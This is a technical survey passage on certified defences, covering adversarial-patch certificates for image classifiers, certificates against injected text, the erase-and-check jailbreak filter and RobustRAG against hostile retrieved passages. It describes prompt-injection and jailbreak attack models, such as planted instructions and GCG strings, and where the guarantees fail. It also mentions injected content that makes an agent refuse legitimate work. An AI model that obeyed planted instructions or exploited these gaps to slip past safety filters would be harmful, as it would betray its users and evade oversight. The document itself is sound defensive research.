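Training matters even more when the evidence for a label is concentrated in one place. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German benchmark of 43 kinds of road sign. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 99.2% of the clean signs, but the defence certified only 4.8% of them. With a smaller network, it certified 1.7% of the signs and none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

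After training on masked signs, with extra masks near the centre, the ResNet-50 reached 60.0% certified accuracy, up from 4.8% for the baseline network. This gain overstates the benefit of the new method, because the baseline network had never trained on masked pictures and PatchCleanser's own networks had. The baseline result still shows that a classifier can be almost perfect on clean pictures and get almost no certificates. Against actual patches, the defence with the baseline network was slightly less accurate than no defence, at 74.6% compared with 76.6%.

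### CertMask's higher figure

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report much better results with *CertMask*, which uses a single round of masking, reaching 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy against 2% patches on ImageNet. The masks overlap so that $k$ different masks hide each possible patch, with $k = 6$ in the main experiments. If all masked copies agree, CertMask returns the shared label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label, assuming those votes come from the $k$ copies in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

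The theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover every patch $k$ times, but not that this voting rule then returns the right label. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs 1,176 masks. Suppose the classifier labels six clean copies "dog", and an attacker who knows the voting rule designs the patch so that one more copy is labeled "dog" and the other 1,169 are labeled "cat". No label has exactly six votes, so the majority rule applies and CertMask returns "cat". Such a patch may be hard to find in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out.

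The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to what other defences certify for detecting an attack alone, which also takes one round of masking. Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% for PatchCleanser with worst-case mask training. Among these ImageNet figures for a 2% patch, this is the highest supported by a proof of recovery.

### Larger, longer and multiple patches

The defender has to choose the budget before building the masks. Overestimating the patch size barely affects clean accuracy and gradually lowers certified accuracy, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64-by-64-pixel patch, which covers about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for a 112-by-112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter. By that size, the band-voting defences they tested could not certify any images.

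Masking also works against the long, thin patches that defeat vertical bands. Thousands of rectangular shapes each cover at most 1% of a 224-by-224 picture, but every one of them fits inside one of six larger rectangles. A strip 5 pixels high and 224 wide, for example, can contain any patch up to 5 pixels high. With masks built from those six shapes, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures against any rectangle covering at most 1% of the picture, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

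Two separate patches are harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. Each round of masking has to hide both patches, so the certificate requires correct labels under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, the number of distinct combinations rises from 666 to 66,711. Certified accuracy on the 500 pictures was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against a single 2% square.

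### Raising an alarm instead

Certified detection needs only one round of masking. The defender compares the label of the unmasked picture with the labels of its one-mask copies and raises an alarm if any of them differ. Suppose the model labels a clean picture correctly under each mask. If a patch then causes the model to mislabel the unmasked picture, the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the right label, which triggers the alarm. The certificate requires 36 correct predictions instead of 666.

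Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, introduced this approach, and PatchCensor and ViP later used it with vision transformers. CrossCert instead compares the outputs of two recovery defences. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch as 69.4% for PatchCensor, 74.6% for ViP and 64.8% for CrossCert.

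These figures are higher than PatchCleanser's mainly because the guarantee is weaker. Minority Reports gives up recovering the right label, yet it and PatchCleanser both certified about 60% of pictures when Xiang and colleagues compared them at the same clean accuracy of about 84%.

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, HiCert, also raises the alarm when a masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked picture but the model's confidence in that copy's label is below a threshold $\tau$. HiCert can then certify a picture even if the model mislabels some masked copies, provided that its confidence in each wrong label is below $\tau$.

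The proof again uses the copy whose mask hides the patch, because the attacker cannot change that copy. If the model labels it correctly, the label differs from the attacker's wrong one and the alarm goes off. If the model labels it incorrectly, its confidence is below $\tau$, so the alarm goes off even if the label matches the attacker's.

PatchGuard++, an earlier defence, applies a threshold in the opposite direction by ignoring low-confidence disagreements. Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules on ImageNet using the same base model, which has 82.5% clean accuracy. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of correctly labelled clean images that set off the alarm.

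| Detection rule | Certified accuracy | Certified, with no alarm on the clean picture | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.9$ | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

At $\tau = 0.8$, HiCert certifies almost every picture that the model labels correctly, but nearly half of those pictures set off the alarm even without a patch. All of its additional certificates are for pictures that cause these false alarms. The false alarms may be acceptable at a checkpoint where guards can inspect flagged pictures, but a system that has to act by itself gains nothing from the additional certificates.

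However, the uncertified pictures are a real risk. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the simplest rule with actual patches, it gave a wrong label and raised no alarm on more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures.

### Certifying pictures as they arrive

The operator of a deployed system can infer from PatchCleanser's 62.1% that most similar pictures are safe, but can't infer whether a particular new picture is one of them.

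A certificate for an incoming image has to work whether or not the image already has a patch. Suppose the defender can prove that no single patch added to the image would change the defence's output. If the image is an attacked version of a clean original, one possible patch would restore the original pixels. The defence must therefore give the same output for the original, so the attack has not changed the result.

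Band voting can already give this kind of certificate when one label has a large enough lead among the votes on the incoming picture, but its clean accuracy is low. PatchCleanser's condition cannot give one once a patch has changed the model's label, as explained earlier. Adding more masks of the same kind doesn't help, because the condition still requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked picture.

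MRCert, the October 2026 defence by Zhou and colleagues, instead looks for agreement with one of the masked copies. It tries the following rules in order:

1. If every two-mask copy agrees with the unmasked picture, return the unmasked picture's label.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label stays the same whichever two further masks the defence adds, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
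4. If nothing passes, return the unmasked picture's label.

The first rule is for clean images, the second for images with one patch, and the third for images with two. The third is needed because an attacked image already has one patch, so adding a hypothetical patch makes two.

An image that passes the first rule gets a certificate if every copy with three masks also gets the same label as the unmasked image. An image that passes the second rule gets one if there is a mask whose label stays the same when any three more masks are added. Of these four masks, one hides the patch already there, one hides the hypothetical new patch, and the other two are used to confirm the answer under the third rule. MRCert gives no certificate to images that reach the last two rules.

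Defenders can also tell from a clean test picture whether MRCert would certify every attacked version of it. The model must label the picture correctly under every combination of four masks, the same condition PatchCleanser sets for two patches. Zhou and colleagues call such a picture *round-trip certified*. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch. It includes *PatchCURE* (2023), a masking defence designed to balance certified accuracy, clean accuracy and speed, and a band-voting defence derived from CrossCert.

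| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| Band voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

For a 16-pixel patch, MRCert's round-trip figure is 38.7%. These figures are lower bounds. When Zhou and colleagues placed real 32-pixel patches on 500 pictures, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 24.8% of the pictures whose original label had been changed by the patch. Checking all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set takes 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

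MRCert's certificate proves only that the defence would have returned the same label for the clean original. The model may misclassify the original too, so a certified label can still be wrong. The certificate assumes that the incoming picture contains at most one patch of the stated size, which the defender cannot check by looking at the picture.

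## Do these guarantees carry over to a span of injected text?

The voting and masking proofs can also apply to text, because they require only a count of the copies of the input that can contain attacker material, and a defender can drop or hide words as easily as parts of an image. But an attacker can insert words as well as overwrite them, which shifts all the text that follows. A document may also state the whole answer in one short phrase, so dropping or hiding that phrase could remove the answer.

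### Keeping random words

In the sparse version of ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, each vote uses a few randomly chosen pixels. The same arithmetic works for tokens. If the attacker has replaced $r$ of a document's $n$ tokens and each sample keeps $k$ of them, a sample contains no attacker tokens with probability

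$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The attacker may control the votes of all other samples, a share of $1-\rho$. As with bands, the right label's lead has to exceed twice that share, $2(1-\rho)$. Since no lead can exceed 1, $\rho$ must be more than one half.

For a 200-token document with 20 tokens kept, $\rho$ is 0.527 if the attacker controls six tokens and 0.473 if the attacker controls seven. The guarantee therefore covers at most six tokens, and even then only if the correct label gets more than 97% of the vote. An instruction as short as "Forward the latest invoice to this address" exceeds that limit, since it has seven words. Keeping five tokens instead of 20 would raise the limit to 25, but five random tokens out of 200 seldom convey much of the document's meaning.

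Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their defence, RanMASK, certified more than half of a set of short news items against changes to any five words. With 90% of each text hidden, the classifier still assigned 91.1% of the items to the right topic. On sentences from film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative, the median certificate covered only two words, and at 90% masking the classifier did no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a single word such as "love", which heavy masking hides in most of the masked copies.

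The certificates from Zeng and colleagues also slightly overstate robustness. The theorem multiplies the attacker's share of the samples by a factor $\beta$, the proportion of those samples that voted for the right label before the attack. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from random word positions, whereas an attacker would choose the words that matter most. For a 40-word text with four words kept, a five-word certificate requires about 87% of the vote under their estimate and 93% in the worst case.

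A bigger problem is that RanMASK compares texts position by position. One inserted word shifts all later words and voids the certificate, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Their defence extends *RS-Del* (2023), a method based on random deletion. It deletes each word with probability $p$ and closes the gaps, so an inserted word that happens to be deleted leaves no trace. If the two leading labels have vote shares $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, no combination of up to

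$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\!\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions and replacements can change the result. In practice the defence estimates the vote shares from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments.

With $p = 0.9$ and a unanimous vote, the certificate again covers six words, however long the document is. The median certificates in the paper's main results cover between two and eight words. To withstand 30 inserted words, the defence would have to delete about 97.7% of the text, leaving fewer than five words of a 200-word document.

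More careful mathematics helps only a little. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the strongest guarantees that the vote shares alone can support for two kinds of random token change. For a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests, the certificates covered 2.02 tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens, assuming the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger bounds than earlier methods, but it addresses changes that preserve a text's meaning, such as swapping in synonyms, and an injected instruction changes the meaning.

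### Keeping consecutive words

An injected span is a single block, so the defender can use the band-voting count from images. A 200-token document contains 181 windows of 20 consecutive tokens, and each window casts a vote. Replacing 30 consecutive tokens affects at most $30 + 20 - 1 = 49$ windows. The right label must then lead by more than 98 votes, which means at least 140 of the 181 if every window votes for one of two labels.

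Suppose the attacker inserts 30 tokens instead. The document grows to 230 tokens and 211 windows. Up to 19 of the original windows are lost because they spanned the insertion point, and the other 162 are unchanged. The 49 new windows all contain inserted text. At worst, the right label loses 19 votes and a rival gains 49, so a lead of more than 68 votes guarantees that the right label still wins. An insertion is easier to withstand than a replacement of the same length because all of the original text remains.

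With a unanimous vote, this defence can withstand the replacement of 71 consecutive tokens or the insertion of 142. Random sampling with 20 visible tokens could withstand only six. The improvement comes from assuming that the attacker's tokens are consecutive. An attacker who can place 30 single tokens at intervals throughout the document can put a token in every window.

The calculation also assumes that most windows contain enough evidence to vote correctly. That may be true when the task is to recognise spam or an article's topic, but many questions depend on one sentence. If a document states a five-token fact once, only 16 windows contain all of it. Even if every other window abstains, a lead of 16 votes is far below the required leads of more than 68 and 98, so the defender cannot certify the answer in either case. A single hostile token appears in up to 20 windows, which in the worst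 case could outvote the 16 that contain the fact.

Wider windows don't solve this, because at most $w - 4$ windows of $w$ tokens contain the whole fact, while $w + 29$ can contain part of a 30-token insertion. Repeating the fact does help. Five mentions far enough apart would give the right answer 80 votes, which is enough against the insertion but not against the replacement.

### Masking a document twice

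Masking leaves most of the document visible in each copy, so it should suit questions that depend on context. No published defence seems to apply double masking to injected text, so the adaptation below is only an illustration.

If the injected text replaces existing tokens, the guarantee needs no new theory, because Xiang and colleagues first give their mask formula for one dimension and a document is a one-dimensional sequence. For a 200-token document, an injected span of at most 30 tokens and six masks, each mask is 58 tokens wide. The masks start 29 tokens apart, except for the last, which moves back to fit. A certificate requires 21 correct predictions, 15 for pairs of different masks and six for a mask used twice, compared with 666 for an image.

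Insertions require a different kind of mask. Blanking out the hidden tokens doesn't work, because the attacked document has more positions than the clean one and the two masked copies would have different lengths. The defender has to delete the masked stretch and close the gap. Let the clean document be $x = ab$ and the attacked one $x' = a\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is the inserted span. If a deleted stretch $W^*$ contains all of $\alpha$, then

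$$x' - W^* = x - V^*,$$

where $V^*$ is the clean text that was deleted along with $\alpha$. The result is the clean document with a shorter stretch missing.

The covering condition becomes a requirement on the document as received. For every length it might have, and for every position and permitted length of the inserted span, at least one stretch in the set must contain the whole span. The correctness condition becomes

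$$F(x - V_1 - V_2) = y$$

for the clean parts $V_1$ and $V_2$ of every pair of stretches that can arise, with at least one of the pair containing the span. The original proof then works at all three exits, provided the defender chooses both stretches on the received document before deleting either.

Inserting 30 tokens into the 200-token document makes it 230 tokens long. Six stretches of 63 tokens cover every possible position of the span. The defence calls the model six times if the model gives the same answer for every copy, and at most 21 times if it doesn't.

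Certifying the clean document in advance takes more work, because the defender doesn't know how long the insertion will be. For any one length, the remaining text depends only on which stretch contains the span and which other stretch the defender deletes, not on the span's position within its stretch. That gives at most 36 predictions for each length, or 1,080 for all lengths from one to 30 tokens, so computation is not the main obstacle for a short document.

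A fact stated only once is still a problem, because one of the masks can hide it. Three mentions are enough if no mask can hide two of them and the model can answer from whichever mention remains. Voting required five mentions against an insertion.

Certifying a defense against attacks in several places would be much harder. For two separate 30-token replacements, a certificate requires correct answers under every combination of four masks. Four of the six 58-token masks above can hide the entire document, so no certificate is possible. Narrower masks would leave some text visible but require many more predictions.

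The procedure also relies on labels that can be checked for an exact match. That works for a category, a date or a multiple-choice answer, but two summaries can agree in substance and differ in every sentence. Text inserted in the middle of a word can also change how the surrounding letters are split into tokens, so a careful implementation would delete characters before tokenising.

Another difficulty is that an added sentence can change what a document means, whereas a patch usually doesn't change what an image shows. A certificate against every 30-token insertion also covers legitimate ones. If a colleague adds that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, a system with such a certificate will still answer "Tuesday". It cannot ignore every short false statement and also accept short corrections unless it has some other way to tell them apart, such as knowing who wrote them.

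### Erasing text to find a harmful request

The best-known certificate for prompts to a language model protects a safety filter's ability to detect harmful requests, which is a different goal from resisting injected text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider a user who adds a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognises it. Their defence, *erase-and-check*, runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened copies, and treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them.

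Suppose the user adds up to $d$ tokens at the end. The defence checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$. One of the copies is exactly the original request $P$. If the filter recognises $P$, no added string $\alpha$ within the budget can hide it. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and averaging over a set of harmful requests, the theorem is

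$$\mathbb{E}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for every } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The defence rejects a prompt if the filter flags any copy, so it doesn't need a vote or a second round to decide which copy to trust. The certified figure is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task and tested on 120 requests. False alarms matter as much, as with any detection guarantee. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the defence correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the trained classifier.

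The budget mainly affects the amount of computation and the number of false alarms. If the added string can be anywhere, the defence has to erase each run of up to $d$ tokens in turn, which produces 3,810 shortened copies for a 200-token prompt and $d = 20$. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to erase every small subset in turn. Erasing up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier.

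Erasing the attacker's text from a jailbreak prompt leaves a harmful request that the filter can flag, but erasing an indirect prompt injection leaves a harmless document. The filter would have to flag a copy that still contains the injected text, and that text may look harmless by itself. For example, "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary sentence in an office email. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and whose address it is, which a filter can't determine from the words alone.

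A defender could run the filter on every short passage of a document. The filter would then flag any hostile instruction it recognises in isolation, whatever text surrounds it. But the attacker chooses the wording, so a guarantee against all injections would require assuming that the filter recognises every hostile instruction the attacker might write.

Erase-and-check also doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts will pass. Kumar and colleagues consider attacks that get harmless prompts rejected unlikely, because users have no reason to block their own prompts. But someone who injects text into another person's input may have a reason. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected content that makes an agent refuse legitimate work. If an agent used erase-and-check on incoming documents, an outsider could get a whole document rejected by adding an openly harmful request to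 it. The certificate would guarantee the rejection if the filter recognised the request and the rest of the document fitted within the erasure budget.

### Ablating only the untrusted part

Random ablation of a language model's input can also delete the developer's instructions along with the attacker's text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), avoids this with a method called *Certified Semantic Smoothing*. It keeps the system prompt and formatting in every copy and samples only from the remaining tokens, which the paper calls the semantic payload. It hides a token by preventing the other tokens from using it, so the rest keep their original positions. A model fine-tuned on prompts with missing tokens processes each copy, and a vote over the results decides whether to refuse or comply.

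Let $N$ be the number of payload tokens, $k$ the number kept and $r$ the number that the attacker changes. The probability $\rho$ of a clean sample has the same formula as before, with $N$ in place of $n$. The theorem in the paper certifies a result if the lead exceeds $1 - 2\rho$, but this threshold is an error. Its proof derives $2(1-\rho)$, which is larger by 1 and is the condition that Levine and Feizi established for images.

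The error invalidates the main certified results. In the recommended setting, the method keeps 70% of the payload, so a sample avoids a single changed token with probability 0.3. The correct condition requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible, so the method cannot certify even one token. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack, but their own formula allows at most seven with 100,000 samples and a unanimous vote. When the method keeps 10% of the payload, the correct limit is six tokens, but the paper reports a median of 28.

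The measured attack rates don't depend on the theorem. When 70% of the payload was kept, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for jailbreak strings, fell from 84.2% to 1.2% on Llama-3-8B. The effect on usefulness is unclear because the paper lists accuracy on ordinary questions as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting. The tests cover jailbreaks but not prompt injections. The threat model allows insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only replacements that leave the length unchanged.

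Dividing the input is still a good idea for injection, and it doesn't depend on the faulty theorem. The software around an agent can normally distinguish the user's text from text that came from a web page or a tool, so it can keep the user's request intact in every copy and apply windows or masks only to the outside text. The guarantee then holds only if the software prevents the attacker from writing into the protected part.

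## Can answers be guaranteed when some retrieved documents are hostile?

When a system retrieves ten documents to answer a query, the outside text arrives in separate pieces with known boundaries. Xiang, Wagner and colleagues (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024) used this separation to build RobustRAG, the first defence against hostile retrieved documents that comes with a proof.

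RobustRAG transfers the idea behind the image defences almost directly. Its lead author, Chong Xiang, also designed PatchGuard and PatchCleanser. Xiang and Mittal had summed up PatchGuard as "small receptive field + secure aggregation". In RobustRAG, the document takes the place of the pixel region, and running the model on each document separately limits the attacker's reach, as the small receptive field did in PatchGuard. In a March 2024 talk, two months before the RobustRAG paper appeared, Xiang (2024) discussed extending the patch defences to other tasks and kinds of data.

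The method suits documents better than images because a hostile document affects only the one run that includes it, whereas a patch can touch many overlapping bands of an image. A single web page is also more likely than a narrow band to contain the whole answer.

### The attacker and the certificate

RobustRAG works on the $k$ highest-ranked passages, which are search results or excerpts from them. The attacker can insert $k'$ passages with any content, anywhere in the list, but cannot edit or reorder the honest passages. Because the list keeps its length, each inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. With ten passages in the list and one inserted passage, the nine highest-ranked honest passages remain. A hostile passage may contain an instruction to the model or a false statement, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain.

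An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but a written biography can be partly right. Xiang and colleagues therefore use a graded certificate. Let $M(r, g)$ be the score of a response $r$ compared with a reference answer $g$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ contain every response that the defended system could give under any attack within the budget. The system has *$\tau$-certifiable robustness* on a query if

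$$M(r, g) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

For a factual question, the score is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so $\tau = 1$ is a certificate in the earlier sense. For a biography, the score runs from 0 to 100, and $\tau$ is a guaranteed minimum score. Certified accuracy is the average $\tau$ over a set of queries.

To compute $\tau$, the defender needs a system in which all possible hostile passages lead to a small, known set of responses.

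This is easy for multiple-choice questions, because each passage's answer can count as one vote. The defender counts the votes from the top $k-k'$ honest passages. If the winner leads the runner-up by more than $k'$, the attacker's $k'$ votes can't close the gap, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the winning option. For example, if six of nine honest passages support option A, two support B and the model finds no answer in the ninth, one hostile passage can raise B to at most three votes, and A still wins.

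If the attacker can instead rewrite $k'$ existing passages of his choice, each rewrite can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's lead among all ten must then exceed $2k'$, as in the count for image bands.

### Filtering keywords

Voting works badly for open questions because "Mount Everest", "Everest is the highest" and "Sagarmatha", the Nepali name, are all right and none of them match. *Secure keyword aggregation* counts words instead of whole answers:

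1. Ask the model the question once for each passage, giving it only that passage and telling it to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Extract the informative words and phrases from each answer, counting each one only once per answer.
3. Keep the words that appear in at least $\mu$ answers.
4. Sort those words alphabetically and ask the model to answer the question again, with only the words as help.

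The threshold is $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer and the defender chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If few passages produced an answer, the threshold falls so that the filter doesn't remove everything.

Each hostile passage can add at most one to a word's count, so $k'$ of them can add at most $k'$. The attacker can therefore change whether a word passes the filter only if it appears in at least $\mu - k'$ but fewer than $\mu$ honest answers. Words that appear in more honest answers always pass, and words that appear in fewer never do.

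Suppose a system answers the question "Which mountain is the highest?" once from each of ten passages, one of them hostile, and keeps only words that appear in at least three answers. "Everest" appears in eight of the answers from the other nine passages, so it passes the filter whatever the attacker writes. "Nepal" appears in two, so the attacker decides whether it passes. "Fuji" appears in none, and the attacker can raise its count only to one, so it is always filtered out. If the ninth answer is "Sagarmatha", that word is also filtered out, even though it is correct, because the attacker can raise its count only to two.

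Only two final prompts are possible, one with "Everest" and one with "Everest" and "Nepal". The defender runs the model on both. If both responses name Everest, no hostile passage can make the system fail on this question.

The proof holds however the model behaves when it reads hostile text, because the count already allows for an attacker who dictates the model's whole answer to the hostile passage. In the final call, the model receives only words that passed the filter. Those words can still mislead it, but the defender has checked every combination that can occur. If the attacker controls $j$ words, there are $2^j$ combinations, and Xiang and colleagues found that $j$ was usually below ten.

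The threshold has to exceed $k'$, or hostile passages can introduce any word. The latest version of the paper uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ for short answers, so ten answers give a threshold of 2. This excludes "Fuji" when one passage is hostile but not when two are, because both can contain the word. If only five passages produce an answer, including the hostile one, the threshold falls to 1 and a single hostile passage can introduce the word. A certificate with these settings therefore requires useful answers from at least five of the nine honest passages.

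### Choosing one token at a time

Reducing a long answer to keywords loses most of its structure. *Secure decoding aggregation* keeps more of it, but requires access to the model's next-token probabilities.

The defence first sets aside passages for which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know". It then writes a single answer, token by token. At each step, it runs the model separately on each remaining passage, together with the answer so far, and adds up the probabilities that these runs give to each token. If the leading token's total exceeds the second's by more than a threshold $\eta$, the defence writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model predicts without any passages. No hostile passage can influence that prediction directly, and the model can predict much of a long text from the sentence so far.

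Let $A$ and $B$ be the two highest totals from the honest passages. Each hostile passage can add between 0 and 1 to any token's total, so the attacker can change the gap $A - B$ by at most $k'$. A large gap, above $\eta + k'$, stays above $\eta$ under every attack, so the defence always writes the leading token. With a medium gap, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the no-passage token but can't force any other token.

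When the gap is small, the outcome depends on $\eta$. To get a different token written, the attacker has to reverse the gap and open a new one larger than $\eta$. He can add at most $k'$, so he can't do that if $\eta$ is at least $k'$. If $\eta$ is smaller, he may be able to insert any token he wants, and the certification fails. The table covers the cases for one hostile passage, excluding exact ties.

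| Possible next token | $\eta = 4$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the leading token | gap above 5 | gap above 2 | gap above 1 |
| Leading token or no-passage token | above 3, up to 5 | up to 2 | never |
| Always the no-passage token | up to 3 | never | never |
| Possibly any token | never | never | gap up to 1 |

The certification procedure starts with an empty answer and follows every possible continuation, splitting in two at each medium gap. The branches of the resulting tree are all the answers that an attacker could cause, and $\tau$ is the lowest score among them.

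Xiang and colleagues use $\eta = 0$ for short answers, where the no-passage token is often wrong. With this setting, a certificate requires a gap above 1 at every token. For biographies they try both $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 4$. The lower value keeps the output closer to the retrieved text but causes many more splits, sometimes giving over a thousand possible answers. In those cases they score a random sample of 100. The lowest score in a sample can be higher than the true minimum, so the biography figures for $\eta = 1$ are estimates rather than guarantees.

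### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The experiments used 100 multiple-choice and 100 short-answer questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, 100 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, and 50 requests for biographies. Each query came with ten passages from Google Search, at most one of which could be hostile. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are several generations behind those in use in 2026.

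On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was between 69% and 71% for all three models. The defended systems answered 76% to 81% of unattacked questions correctly, compared with about 80% for ordinary RAG, so the defense lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points. Mistral's certified accuracy was above 50% with three hostile passages out of ten. With five, it was zero, because no guarantee is possible unless benign passages outnumber hostile ones.

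Certified accuracy was much lower on open questions. The table gives the clean score and then the certified score, in per cent for short answers and out of 100 for biographies. The biography figures for decoding use $\eta = 4$.

| Model and method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no passages | 8.0 | 30.0 | 59.4 |
| Mistral, ordinary RAG | 69.0 / 0 | 61.0 / 0 | 78.4 / 0 |
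| Mistral, keywords | 71.0 / 38.0 | 61.0 / 26.0 | 64.8 / 46.6 |
| Mistral, decoding | 62.0 / 37.0 | 62.0 / 29.0 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama 2, no passages | 2.0 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2, ordinary RAG | 61.0 / 0 | 57.0 / 0 | 71.8 / 0 |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64.0 / 34.0 | 56.0 / 31.0 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Llama 2, decoding | 61.0 / 31.0 | 53.0 / 36.0 | 62.4 / 41.6 |

A model that ignores retrieved text is immune to hostile passages, so its clean score is also a guaranteed score. Without passages, Mistral gets 30% on Natural Questions, slightly more than either version of RobustRAG certifies. On biographies, it scores 59.4 without passages, while RobustRAG certifies at most 51.2. RobustRAG still gives Mistral about twice the clean accuracy on Natural Questions, which is a good reason to use it. Its guarantee is far more useful on RealtimeQA, where the model can't know the answers from its training.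 There, RobustRAG certifies 38%, compared with 8% without passages.

The tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy depends largely on the filter settings. In the first version of the paper, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the keyword method with Mistral reached 59% clean and 45% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA. The latest version lists $\alpha = 0.2$ and reports 71% clean and 38% certified accuracy. A lower threshold lets through more words from both honest and hostile documents, which would explain why clean accuracy rose and certified accuracy fell.

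An attacker who can rewrite any one of the ten passages is harder to defend against than one who adds a passage. Under the rewriting attack, Mistral's certified accuracy falls from 71% to 59% on multiple-choice questions. On RealtimeQA short answers, it falls from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with decoding.

Xiang and colleagues also ran two attacks. One planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and the other planted false text written by GPT-4. Each was repeated several times within a single passage. The instruction reduced Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA with ordinary RAG to 5%. With the keyword defence, accuracy was 72%, although 15% of responses contained the attacker's answer. The same attacks were used against both systems, so an attacker who designs passages to get past the keyword defence might do better. The proof guarantees only that accuracy on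 these questions can't fall below 38%.

RobustRAG runs the model on each passage separately, but each run processes much less text, so on one graphics card it took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The keyword method may reduce clean accuracy more than these results suggest. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which Xiang co-wrote and which presents a successor, tested the keyword method on newer models. With GPT-4o-mini, clean accuracy fell from 77% to 71% on RealtimeQA and from 66.6% to 60.4% on Natural Questions. The biography score fell most, from 81 to 61.2 out of 100. But with a prompt injection in the last of the ten passages, ordinary RAG scored only 9.8 on biographies, while the keyword method scored 61.4. The paper does not calculate certified accuracy for the keyword method on the newer models. The proof works for any model, so one that reads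 single passages more accurately should produce more certificates, but nobody has measured how many.

### Reading passages in groups

The latest version of RobustRAG can also let the model read several passages at once. The defender divides the ranked list into groups of $\omega$ passages, runs the model on each group separately and aggregates the answers as before. As with wider image bands, larger groups give each run more information, but a hostile passage also spoils the run for the benign passages in its group.

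An inserted passage also moves every later passage down one place, which can change how the passages are grouped. With six passages in pairs, a hostile passage at the top produces the groups (hostile, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). At the bottom, it produces (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, hostile). In the middle pair, it leaves (1, 2) and (4, 5) untouched. Because the untouched groups depend on where the hostile passage lands, the defender has to certify each possible arrangement, three in this example, and take the lowest result.

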